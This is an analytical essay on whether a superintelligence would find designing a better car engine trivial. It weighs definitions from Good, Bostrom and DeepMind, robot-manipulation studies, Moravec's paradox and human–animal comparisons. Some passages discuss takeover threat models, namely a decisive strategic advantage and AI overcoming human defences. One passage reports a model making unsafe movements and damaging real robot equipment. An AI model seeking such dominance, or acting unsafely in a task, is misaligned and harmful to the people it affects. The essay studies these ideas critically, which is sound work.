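# Would a superintelligent system find building a better car engine trivial?

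## The argument and the terms it uses

The triviality claim is that tasks people find hard would be trivial to a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. For example, engineers have worked on the car engine for more than a century, and improving it further now takes a large team, costly test equipment and years of effort. If the triviality claim is right, a superintelligence would find this about as easy as a person finds picking up a pencil from a table. The engine and the pencil illustrate the claim but are not evidence for it.

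The claim matters because people who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe have to explain why human defences would fail. If whatever is hard for people is trivial to the system, security measures and armies might hardly slow it down. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives as the first proposition of Bostrom's case that enough intelligence relative to everyone else brings a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough for world domination. (Whether the danger depends on anything so strong is a separate matter.)

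### What counts as a superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave an early definition of such a system. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than even the cleverest person at all "intellectual activities". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He concluded that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) reports never having seen anyone cite the paper for anything other than this passage.

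An engine is a machine, so Good's definition already includes superiority at engine design, and no separate argument is needed. But the definition doesn't specify how much time or computing power the work would take. A machine could surpass every human engineer and still need a great deal of both for each new engine.

Discussions of this topic usually start from Bostrom's 2014 definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans at thinking in virtually every domain of interest. *AI as IA* (2025) shows that Bostrom deliberately left open how anyone would build such an intellect and whether it would be conscious. He also allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which far surpass people in one field and are no use outside it. A program that designed superb engines and could do nothing else would be one of these. Its success would show that computation can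 solve engine design, but not what a general superintelligence could do in other fields.

Neither Good nor Bostrom attached a number to the idea, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) try to in *From AGI to ASI*. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) for one that beats large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. To make the second definition concrete, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a whole research field or a large corporation, spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The technology is limited to 2010 because people could otherwise, in theory, match any ASI by first building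 one and giving it the problem.

The human side of this comparison adds up to hundreds of thousands of person-years, so a system that met the bar should produce a better engine design than a large manufacturer could in a decade. But the bar allows the system a tenth of that time, which is one year. A system could therefore qualify as an ASI and still work for months on a problem of that size, so the task would not be trivial in the way that picking up a pencil is.

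Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" test, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. In the engine case, every engineer at a car company could join the project and the result would hardly improve. The researchers decided against this test, partly because it might be much harder to meet. People can use AI to amplify their own abilities, perhaps far into the superhuman range, and would then still have something to add. The researchers also thought the name would mislead, because people would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile, even if they had no useful thinking left to contribute.

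### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which an intellect could exceed the human one, and an engine project would go differently under each.

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes Bostrom's description of a speed superintelligence as a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". The standard example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces how a biological brain works. According to *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed would finish a book in seconds and a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. An emulated engineer would still go through every calculation and false start that a human engineer goes through, only faster.

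A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing system. Bostrom's example in *Superintelligence* is an organisation with a huge and very efficiently coordinated staff of knowledge workers, who together can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology. He adds that such an organisation could still get a few big questions entirely wrong and collapse. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains that the collective form does best on work that splits into parts. Engine development splits fairly well, since one group can work on fuel injection while another works on bearings, and car makers already organise it that way. Bostrom's earlier essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* does not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences,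 because they are not intellects and do many things much worse than a single brain does, such as holding a real-time conversation.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". It could carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice at all. Bostrom explains this by comparing humans with other animals. A dog could not read a wiring diagram even if it had more time. Quality superintelligence might be needed for problems in which many things depend on each other and no step can be checked separately. Bostrom suggests some scientific breakthroughs and perhaps the old problems of philosophy, where he compares the most celebrated human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. Designing a better engine probably does not belong on this list. Changing the combustion chamber does alter the heat that the piston has to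 survive, but engineers can usually change one part and measure what happens.

The three forms differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach, the tasks each can do as it stands. Their indirect reach is the same, because each could eventually build the others. Only direct reach supports the triviality claim, because an agent that must first build a better mind to design an engine is doing something much more laborious than picking up a pencil.

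### The argument in five steps

The five-step argument below combines claims that different writers make separately, and any one of them would not necessarily accept every step. "Capability gap" means the difference between what two agents can achieve on the same tasks with the same resources.

1. How difficult a task is depends on the agent that attempts it.
2. Cognitive abilities far above the human level are possible.
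3. The capability gap between a superintelligence and humans would resemble the gap between humans and animals.
4. Across a gap of that size, human engineering tasks, such as making a better car engine, become trivial.
5. So the obstacles that humans face, or could put in a superintelligence's way, would in general be trivial to it too.

Hardly anyone would dispute premise 1. For example, a crossword that occupies a learner of English for an evening may take a native speaker ten minutes. But the premise leaves open how easy a task must be to count as trivial, so "trivial" needs its own definition.

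Premise 2 has the most direct support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction, argues for it. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. MIRI also argues that the width of the birth canal has limited the size of the human brain, while an AI can gain computing power by being connected to more chips. Its other example is the board game Go, where programs went from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best within about a year. The hardware comparison is the better guide here, because Go has fixed rules and a program can learn it by playing against itself, while an engine designer cannot learn that way. AISafety.info, an educational project on AI risk, adds that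 an AI could copy itself as easily as a person copies files, and the copies could share skills and information far more easily than people can.

Critics of the wider argument can accept much of this. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk against Bostrom's conclusions, explains the premise with an analogy: evolution produced the cheetah but had no direct path to the motorcycle, which is faster, so there may also be minds that engineers could build but evolution could not reach. The speaker says the smartest possible mind might be twice or sixty thousand times as smart as people, and calls this an empirical question that nobody knows how to answer. The speaker later objects that human-level intelligence could be a trade-off, so that a much smarter mind would be crippled in some other way. That is possible, but the talk offers no evidence for it, and the hardware advantages would remain.

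Premise 2 does not require a superintelligent system to have unlimited ability, and its defenders do not claim that it would. AISafety.info expects such a system to hugely outperform people in science and engineering but not to be able to solve every problem. Genewein and colleagues hold that an ASI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because physics limits what any system can do and some problems need more computation than any system could perform.

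Premise 3 is a claim about how large the gap would be, and it is supported mostly by pictures. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes one that puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, an average person and Einstein on a single line, with the last two almost touching. On this picture, an AI that took ten years to climb from the chimpanzee to the average person might reach Einstein a day later. In another picture, similar to the pencil comparison, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky compares humanity to ants whose heap lies where people want to put a skyscraper. The builders destroy the heap without trying to kill the ants. *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* quotes the remark while criticising Yudkowsky's reasoning. The comparison illustrates indifference across a large gap, but it doesn't support the idea that the superior party finds its own projects easy, because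 skyscrapers are hard for people to build.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which does not follow from the first three. A larger gap should make a task easier, but how much easier depends on what made the task hard. A superintelligence could remove most of the difficulty if engineers struggle because they cannot hold enough of the problem in mind or try enough variants, but it may remove little if they are waiting for a part to wear out on a test stand.

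Premise 5 generalises from engineering to obstacles of every kind. The Idle Words talk gives some counterexamples. Stephen Hawking could not have persuaded a cat to get into a carrier, and Einstein would have had to force it in while it fought back. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to defeat the country's emus and failed because the birds scattered. These cases show that a large lead in intelligence does not automatically bring control over a creature that resists. They are weaker evidence about what a determined superior could do, since Australia committed only a small part of its resources to the emus. They are also irrelevant to premise 4, because an engine does not resist. A person could therefore accept that engines would be trivial and still reject premise 5.

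### Designing, manufacturing and improving an engine

The phrase "making a better car engine" covers three achievements, and a superintelligence might find one of them trivial without finding the others so.

Designing an engine means fully specifying the shape of every part, the materials, the permitted error in each dimension and the control software. Because the result is information, Good's "intellectual activities" and Bostrom's "cognitive performance" apply most directly to this kind of work, and their definitions of superintelligence give the most reason to expect superhuman ability here. AI systems already do some of this work. Keil (2026), in *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, an essay on the site of the investment firm a16z, reports that leading models can generate computer-aided design files, lay out custom circuit boards and choose parts from suppliers' stock.

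Manufacturing an engine means building it from the specification. That takes raw materials, foundries, machine tools, and workers or robots, and a system with none of these cannot manufacture anything, however good its design. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the means by which an AI acts on the world will matter greatly, but they leave forecasts about robotics out of their analysis. A factory can also manufacture an engine without any new design, as when it builds one under licence from another company.

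How hard it is to improve on existing engines depends on how good they already are and how much more improvement physics allows. A student can design an engine that runs but is far worse than the best ones on sale. The word "better" also needs a measure. An engine might burn less fuel but cost twice as much, or deliver more power but wear out sooner, and whether it is better depends on what the buyer wants. Even with the measure fixed, a designer's claim that a new engine will beat the old one is a prediction until somebody builds the engine and runs it.

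## What makes a task trivial, and what the pencil comparison shows

Premise 4 is that human engineering tasks become trivial across a large enough capability gap. Judging it requires a definition of "trivial". A task is trivial for a given agent if it passes four tests:

1. The agent succeeds almost every time.
2. The agent finishes quickly.
3. The task takes only a tiny share of the energy, money, computing power and other resources that the agent has.
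4. The agent does not have to learn anything new or work out a plan first.

Picking up a pencil passes all four for most adults. Other tasks that people might call easy fail one of them.

| Task, for an ordinary adult | Reliable | Quick | Tiny share of resources | No new learning or planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a pencil | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaving bread dough to rise overnight | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
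| Throwing a basketball into the hoop from the halfway line | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paying the deposit on a house by bank transfer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tying an unfamiliar knot from a diagram | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Some engine tasks fail to be trivial in these ways. Running a finished engine on a test stand for several hundred hours may take an engineer as little effort as rising dough takes a baker, but it is slow. A program that produced a new design every second, of which one in fifty worked, would be fast but unreliable, like the basketball player, and someone would still have to find out which designs worked.

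An agent can pass the resource test simply by being large. A government that spends a ten-thousandth of its budget on an engine programme gives up very little, even if the programme's engineers struggle for years. Similarly, a collective superintelligence made up of many coordinated minds could devote a tiny share of its resources to the project while the minds assigned to it worked hard.

Designing a better engine could pass the learning test even though nobody has made that engine before. A pencil lies in a slightly different place each time someone reaches for it, and a fluent speaker produces new sentences all day without studying any grammar. Engine design would pass if each new engine were a fresh case of a skill the superintelligence already had, but not if the system first had to run experiments to learn how a new alloy behaves.

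Machines can also do well on one test and badly on another. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports experiments in which OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robots. On ten tasks that mostly involved picking things up and putting them down with one arm, the model succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, which is close to passing the reliability test. It did far worse on time. Making a simulated humanoid walk for 30 seconds took 250 queries at about 40 seconds each, or more than two and a half hours in total, with the simulation paused during each query. The robot still ended 6.5 metres short of its goal. On a harder set of two-armed tasks, Astra succeeded in 13 of 50 trials and used 1.13 billion tokens (the chunks of text that language models read and write), or about 23 million per trial.

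### Difficulty for one agent and costs for every agent

Some tasks stop being difficult when a better-suited agent does them. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an essay on AI progress, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers, which would take a person weeks, almost certainly with mistakes. The processor in a cheap smartphone can do more of these multiplications in one second than a person could in a lifetime, and each uses about as much energy as there is in 0.00003 grams of fat. The calculation needs only a few million very simple operations, but people find it hard because the human brain is badly suited to it.

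Chess is a less extreme case. The free program Stockfish, running on a laptop, would easily beat Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best player in history. But it cannot do as much chess in a second as a person does in a lifetime. According to the essay, this is because chess depends partly on judging complex patterns, which brains do reasonably well. A machine can therefore beat every human at a task that is not trivial for it. If a superintelligence were as far ahead of human engineers as Stockfish is ahead of Carlsen, it would win any design contest, but designing each engine might still take it some effort.

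Other requirements are the same for every agent. Heating a litre of water from 20°C to boiling takes about 335 kilojoules. A cleverer agent can waste less heat or use a stronger heater, but it can't lower that figure. Engine projects have such requirements too, since metal has to melt and parts have to run for some time before they wear. An agent might avoid some of them by choosing a design with fewer castings, or by predicting wear instead of measuring it, but the rest stay the same however capable it is. A rich agent could still regard the energy bill as trivial, but money would not shorten a test that has to run for a month.

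### Why a pencil is easy to pick up

Five things make picking up a pencil easy for a person, and human engineers have hardly any of them when they work on an engine.

One requirement is a suitable hand. In *HRDexDB* (Lim, Ha and colleagues, 2026), people grasped 100 everyday objects weighing 3 to 533 grams and succeeded in all 541 attempts. Operators wearing wrist trackers and motion-sensing gloves then tried to reproduce those grasps with four robot hands, and succeeded 60% to 90% of the time, depending on the hand. Humans were in charge in both cases, so a lack of intelligence can't explain the drop. Some of it may come from the remote control and from copying grasps that suited human fingers. The researchers also noticed that two of the robot hands had thumbs with limited movement, which made certain pinches hard to reproduce. In *PACT* (2026), a study of robot hand design, success on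 ten everyday objects was 86% with one hand, 64% with another and 32% with a hand that could grip only with its fingertips.

People also have excellent control of their hands, shaped by evolution and refined by childhood practice, so they can reach for a pencil without calculating the angles of their finger joints. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks discussed the cheap plastic grabbers people use to reach things on high shelves. These have two crude fingers, a single grasping motion and no sense of touch, yet Brooks judged that anyone using one was more dexterous than any robot hand up to that time. His comparison was informal, and robots have improved since, but it suggests that good control can make up for a poor hand. Lim and colleagues' results show that it does so only in part.

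Engineers have no comparable innate ability for designing engines. Humans did not evolve to calculate how heat flows through a cylinder head, so engineers rely on years of training and on software and instruments that other people made.

Picking up a pencil also leaves plenty of room for error. The fingers can close a centimetre to the left or right of the intended spot and still lift it. The gap between an engine's crankshaft and the bearings that support it is typically a few hundredths of a millimetre, and an error of that size can ruin the crankshaft and the bearings.

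Feedback is also immediate. A person who feels the pencil slipping tightens their grip, and a failed attempt wastes a second and breaks nothing. An engine designer may learn that a part is too weak only when it fails after hundreds of hours of running and destroys the prototype.

Finally, the person needs no help or materials. The pencil is already on the table, and moving it is a much smaller job than making one from wood and graphite. An engine project needs metal, machine tools and usually several suppliers.

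Accurate simulations and great skill at design might do for a superintelligence what a hand and practised control do for a person with a pencil. It could also calculate dimensions more carefully than people do. But slow feedback and the need for materials come from the engine and the physical world, so greater intelligence would not automatically remove them.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that human reasoning tasks tend to be easy for computers and human physical skills tend to be hard. It comes from *Mind Children* (1988), in which the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

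His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been perceiving and moving for up to a billion years, and the results are built into large parts of the human brain. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are still bad at it. On this view, people are so expert at picking up pencils that they don't notice how much work it involves.

Some evidence for that hidden work comes from the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement and contains roughly four fifths of the brain's neurons. This share is only a rough guide to how much computation movement needs, because most of these cells are very small and the cerebellum also contributes to thinking. The Galbot team's walking experiment shows the detail involved more directly. For each half-second of movement, Astra had to supply 1,625 mutually consistent numbers describing the robot's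 speed, posture and joints. If they were inconsistent, the robot could step on the spot or fall over.

The paradox weakens the pencil comparison, but if Moravec was right, it also somewhat supports the triviality claim. He thought abstract reasoning was "not all that intrinsically difficult; it just seems so when we do it". The reasoning in engine design might then be more like multiplying large numbers, which is hard for people only because their brains are not made for it.

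In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the paradox and points out that nobody has ever tested it. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each one is for people and for AI. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, mostly ones where people and machines differ. They ignore thousands of tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and tend to leave out tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts. The tasks that remain are bound to fit the paradox.

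Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked in closed settings with complete rules, such as puzzles about stacking blocks, and failed outside them. Reasoning about the real world needs common sense, which believers in the paradox usually list as hard for machines. Narayanan suggests that abstract reasoning may depend on what animal brains had already learned, rather than being a separate skill. He adds that the paradox has a poor record at prediction. People used to cite computer vision as a task that was hard for machines, until its performance jumped around 2012.

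Narayanan's point about the choice of tasks is a good reason not to use the paradox to predict what AI will do next. It weakens the pencil comparison less, because that comparison requires only one clear case of a physical act that is easy for people and hard for a machine that reasons well. His distinction between closed and open settings matters more for engines, because engine design, unlike chess or Go, is an open setting. If he is right, Moravec's remark about abstract thought could hold for board games without holding for engineering.

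### What robots could do with small objects in 2026

In 2026, robots set up for a particular job could pick up pencil-sized objects almost as reliably as people can. In *Robotic Desk Organization*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that tidies a desk with a real robot arm and a soft gripper. They tested it on three pens, three erasers and three cases of pencil leads, ten times each. The robot touched the table with its fingertips, then slid them inwards until they met the object. It failed once in 90 attempts, when an eraser jammed in the gripper. When the fingers closed without touching the table, the robot succeeded fewer than six times in ten with objects 9 millimetres high or less, a range that includes most pencils. Touching the table helped because the robot didn't need to know the object's exact height.

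Pens were still hard to pick up from cluttered desks. Their shiny surfaces caused errors in the depth camera's readings, and their round barrels slipped out of a shallow grip. A deeper grip sometimes also picked up the sheet of paper underneath.

Other specialised systems did similarly well. In *Safe and Steerable Geometric Motion Policies for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a robot hand grasped household objects in 111 of 120 trials and had most trouble with low or heavy ones. The gripper in *Active Surface-Driven Reconfigurable Gripper* (2026), designed for thin objects, lifted flat sheets as thin as 0.08 millimetres without a mistake. At the second World Humanoid Robot Games in August, teams whose robots worked without human control won four of the eight contests for robot hands, according to a Beijing Daily report by Xia (2026), *灵巧手比拼0.1毫米的精细*. One of the four involved moving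 beans with tweezers. In another, the winning robot lined up an electric screwdriver with a screw to within a tenth of a millimetre, after its team had used the time since the preliminary round to improve the robot's vision under the hall's lights.

General-purpose models need less preparation, but they are much less consistent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, let GPT-6 Astra steer two simulated robot arms without any extra training for the job. They used 42 tasks from a robotics benchmark and ran each one 50 times. Astra completed 22% of the trials, more than any of the 40 robot-trained controllers on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Its results on individual tasks varied enormously:

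| Task (simulated) | GPT-6 Astra | Best robot-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the named object and lift it 10 cm | 84% | 28% (best of the four highest-ranked only) |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 1% |
| Fill a pen holder | 0% | 22% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59% |
| Claim a matching mahjong tile | 0% | 90% |

The comparison slightly favours Astra, because the researchers gave it written task descriptions that the other controllers did not get. The mahjong result fits Moravec's observation well. In at least one run, Astra correctly identified which of its tiles matched the opponent's, but it never completed the move. Zhang and colleagues also tried the model on real robots and stopped after it repeatedly made unsafe movements and damaged equipment.

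Anthropic found a similar split with its model, Claude. In June 2026 it reported that the latest versions could program a robot dog largely by themselves but still struggled to move a beach ball precisely. A month later, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models by giving them control of a range of robot bodies. On a set of 40 tasks for a simulated arm, the models got further through the steps than earlier ones had, but none completed more than 5.5% of the full tasks.

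Robots also cope badly with change. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark, one controller's success rate fell from 54% to 34% when conditions differed from those it had trained on. General models adapt better but are too slow to act in real time. In *MESA* (2026), GPT-6.1-Sol controlled a simulated robot and typically spent 13 times as long computing as the robot spent moving. A person can pick up a pencil from an unfamiliar desk in about a second. None of these systems showed that combination of speed, reliability and adaptability.

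### Which part of the comparison holds

The robot results support premise 1, that difficulty depends on the agent. A person can pick up a small object without effort, and a robot built to tidy desks can do it almost every time, while a language model may need a long computation to do the same. Engines are no exception, so the effort human engineers put into one is weak evidence of how much a very different agent would need.

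People find picking up a pencil trivial because their hands and brains are specialised for grasping, not because of their general intelligence. Toddlers can pick up crayons well before they can add, and a brilliant engineer picks up a pencil no better than anyone else. Under the triviality claim, high general intelligence would make engines easy, but the pencil is not an example of general intelligence making a task easy.

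Astra's results complicate this a little. It lifted the named object in 84% of trials, while GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 20% with the same controls. Zhang and colleagues gave neither model any training for the robot. Better general abilities may therefore have replaced some of the specialised equipment, although something in Astra's original training could also explain the gain. Any replacement is far from complete. When the Galbot team had Astra keep turning a cylinder in a robot hand, it held the correct orientation 0.5% of the time, compared with 77% for a controller trained only for that task.

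Defenders of the triviality claim can reasonably reply that if specialised equipment makes tasks easy, a superintelligence could build some for engineering. It could write its own engine simulators, train small programs to design particular parts and build robots to assemble prototypes. People did not evolve to multiply large numbers, but they built calculators that make it trivial.

Astra has already done something like this on a small scale. Zhang and colleagues asked it to play a simulated piano with two robot hands. Astra wrote a program that sent 45 joint commands to the hands every twentieth of a second, because choosing each movement itself as the music played would have been far too slow. It improved the program over a series of practice runs, and the finished program could run without Astra's slow reasoning.

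A general model can also work alongside specialised equipment. On the Galbot team's two-armed tasks, Astra alone succeeded in 26% of trials, and a robot-trained controller alone succeeded in about 16% on a comparable mix of tasks. When Astra supervised and corrected that controller, the success rate was 48%, with the controller supplying 86% of the movements. But on the simpler one-armed tasks, the combination did slightly worse than Astra alone, because the controller was poorly suited to those tasks and its suggestions may have interfered.

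The reply shows that engineering could become easy for a superintelligence even though general intelligence alone doesn't make pencils easy for people. But it also changes the triviality claim. A system that first has to build and train its equipment is learning something new, so its first engine would fail the learning test. In Bostrom's terms, the engine would be within the system's indirect reach rather than its direct reach. Later engines could be trivial if they were similar enough to the first for the same equipment to work.

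The preparation time would depend mainly on feedback. Astra could practise the piano quickly because the simulator scored every attempt. An engine simulator is useful only if its predictions match how real engines behave, and checking that can require slow tests.

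## The comparison with animals, and whether intelligence has one scale

Premise 3 is that the gap between a superintelligence and humans would resemble the gap between humans and animals. The pencil comparison does not support this premise. People who defend the premise usually compare humans with chimpanzees, lions or ants. These comparisons support several conclusions, only some of which are relevant to engines.

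### The scale, the lions and the staircase

Yudkowsky drew the best-known picture of the gap in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*. He argued that people imagine intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein because they deal only with other people in daily life. His own line includes a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot almost beside Einstein, and continues far to the right of both men. He placed the two men so close together because their brains are nearly the same. He noted that both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps some minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more in design.

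Yudkowsky also thought that minds could be far more intelligent than Einstein's. Human brains evolved for tasks such as hunting and arguing over food, and a person needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. When Yudkowsky showed his diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". This astonished Yudkowsky, who associated that end of the line with minds such as a computer the size of Jupiter. Most of his examples of such minds came from science fiction, and he admitted that generalising from fiction is a fallacy.

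If the diagram is right, minds far beyond Einstein's are possible, and an AI that reached the level of an ordinary person might pass Einstein soon afterwards. But the diagram ranks only minds, so it doesn't show how much intelligence it takes to build a better engine, or whether a lack of intelligence is what limits engine projects.

Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) adds invented numbers to the line. Flatworms score 10, rats 30, chimpanzees 60, the village idiot 90, the average person 98 and Einstein 100. Alexander based the spacing on evolution, which took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees and only about five million more to get to humans. He attributes the difference between an average person and Einstein to random variation alone. If an AI were as smart as a rat in 2020 and gained two points a year, it would match the village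 idiot in 2050 and Einstein in 2055. On a more conventional scale, with the village idiot at 60 and Einstein at 200, going from one to the other would take seventy years instead of five.

Alexander then points out that lions are bigger, stronger and faster than people, but people keep them in zoos and have nearly wiped them out. He credits this entirely to human intelligence. He expects superintelligences to be as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond the village idiot, and worries that they would have the same sort of advantage over people that people have over lions.

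Alexander's own numbers don't support that step. Einstein is 10 points above the village idiot, so the superintelligence would score 110. The village idiot is 30 points above a chimpanzee, and lions presumably score lower still. To be as far above Einstein as the village idiot is above a chimpanzee, an AI would need 130 points, which it would reach in 2070. It might well get there, but an AI that had only just become superintelligent in Alexander's sense would not yet be as far above people as people are above lions.

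Urban (2015), in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, comes closer to saying that a better engine would be trivial, because he compares what different minds can do. He argues that a chimpanzee whose brain ran thousands of times faster still couldn't use a set of custom tools to assemble an intricate model, even in ten years, while a person could do it in a few hours. A chimpanzee can get used to seeing a skyscraper but will never realise that people built it. Urban places animals and humans on a staircase of intelligence and imagines a machine two steps above humans. The machine's advantage over people would be as large as people's advantage over chimpanzees, and people couldn't understand what it did even if it tried to explain. For a machine near the top of the staircase, he compares the gap to the one between people and ants.

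Urban offers no evidence about how many steps there are above humans or how far apart they are. His examples also show impossible tasks becoming possible, while the triviality claim depends on a hard task becoming trivial. A chimpanzee can't assemble the model, but a person still needs several hours and some planning to do it. Building a skyscraper is also impossible for chimpanzees, and it remains very hard for people.

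Building a better engine is hard but possible for people, so the comparable task for chimpanzees is one they find hard but possible, such as cracking nuts with stones. Young chimpanzees usually need several years to learn this, while an adult person can do it within minutes. This supports the triviality claim, although people also have better hands for the task. It is a much less impressive example than the skyscraper, because nut cracking is simple and gives immediate feedback.

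### How wide the human range is

A year after writing the FAQ, Alexander began to doubt the scale. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he discusses data collected by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which studies the pace of AI progress. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved fairly gradually until AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. If the human range were as narrow as Yudkowsky's diagram suggests, programs should have crossed it quickly.

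Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, had already explained why people with similar brains might perform very differently. Her extreme case is a dead person's brain, which can look much like a living one. She also imagined a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, where some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others can barely move, perhaps because of a broken fuel tank. An afternoon of tinkering could fix a broken car because somebody has already done the hard work of design. A person building a first car from scratch could not expect to make it faster so easily. Similarly, the cleverest people may have fewer harmful mutations in a brain design that everyone shares.

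Her argument was about how fast AI would improve, but it also undermines using anatomy to measure a capability gap, because two agents with nearly the same design can get very different results.

Alexander considered several explanations for the slow progress in chess. One was that human brains are not made for chess and have to imitate a chess computer very inefficiently. He compared this to a child who has a powerful gaming computer that can run only Minecraft and has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. The worst human players might then be about as bad as anyone can be, and programs would start at their level and have a long way to improve. But human brains should be well suited to driving, and in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

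Another explanation was that the human range really is enormous. Alexander tried out a "Zoological IQ" scale on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. On this scale, Einstein is further above the average person than the average person is above a chimpanzee. Brain size gives this weak support. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference of 450. The largest chimpanzee brains are about 500, which is 550 below the smallest of the men's. But brain size is a poor guide to intelligence, and Alexander found it hard to believe that the human range could be so wide.

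He ran into a deeper problem with the encephalisation quotient, a measure of brain size that allows for body size. Even when people agree on the scores, they have no agreed way to say which gap between them is bigger. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. Chimpanzees score five times as high as mice, and humans score three times as high as chimpanzees, so the step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio. By subtraction, the steps are 2 points and 5 points, so the step from chimpanzee to human is larger.

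If the range of human intelligence is wide, some people have had a very large lead over others, and it did not make engineering trivial for them. In the late 1920s Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard spent several years designing refrigerators, and none of their designs reached the market. This is only one case, and business conditions had a lot to do with the outcome. If the range is narrow, no human example can show what a large lead would do, and the argument has to rely on the comparison with animals.

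### What apes and toddlers can do

Few experiments have compared humans and other apes on a broad set of tasks. In one of the largest, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but had not started school. Each took 16 kinds of test, totaling three to five hours over several days. The physical tests covered space, quantities and causes, and the social tests covered learning from others, communication, and understanding what others see and want.

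The researchers were testing two explanations of human cognition. If people have greater general intelligence, including better memory and faster learning, the children should have led by about the same amount on every test. If people evolved special skills for learning from one another, the children should have led mainly on the social tests.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
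|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get an out-of-reach reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Following a hidden reward as it changes place | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tests | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

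The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tests, and the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. These totals are only a rough guide, because participants could get many of the physical tests right by guessing. The largest difference was in learning by watching. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that toddlers think about the physical world about as well as chimpanzees do, and that their social skills let them learn everything else from the people around them. They also raised the possibility that people have a special talent for understanding hidden causes, which may include other people's thoughts, because the children did better than the chimpanzees on the tests of cause and effect that did not involve using a tool.

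Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, rejected this style of comparison. They listed nine studies, including this one, that found humans superior, and in all nine the two groups differed in more than species. Experimenters tested the apes in cages and the children outside them. Most of the apes had grown up in institutions, without the everyday pointing and handing over of objects that the children had practised at home. In one earlier study, two apes raised among people used pointing to find hidden objects about as well as children did, but the researchers averaged their scores with those of the other apes.

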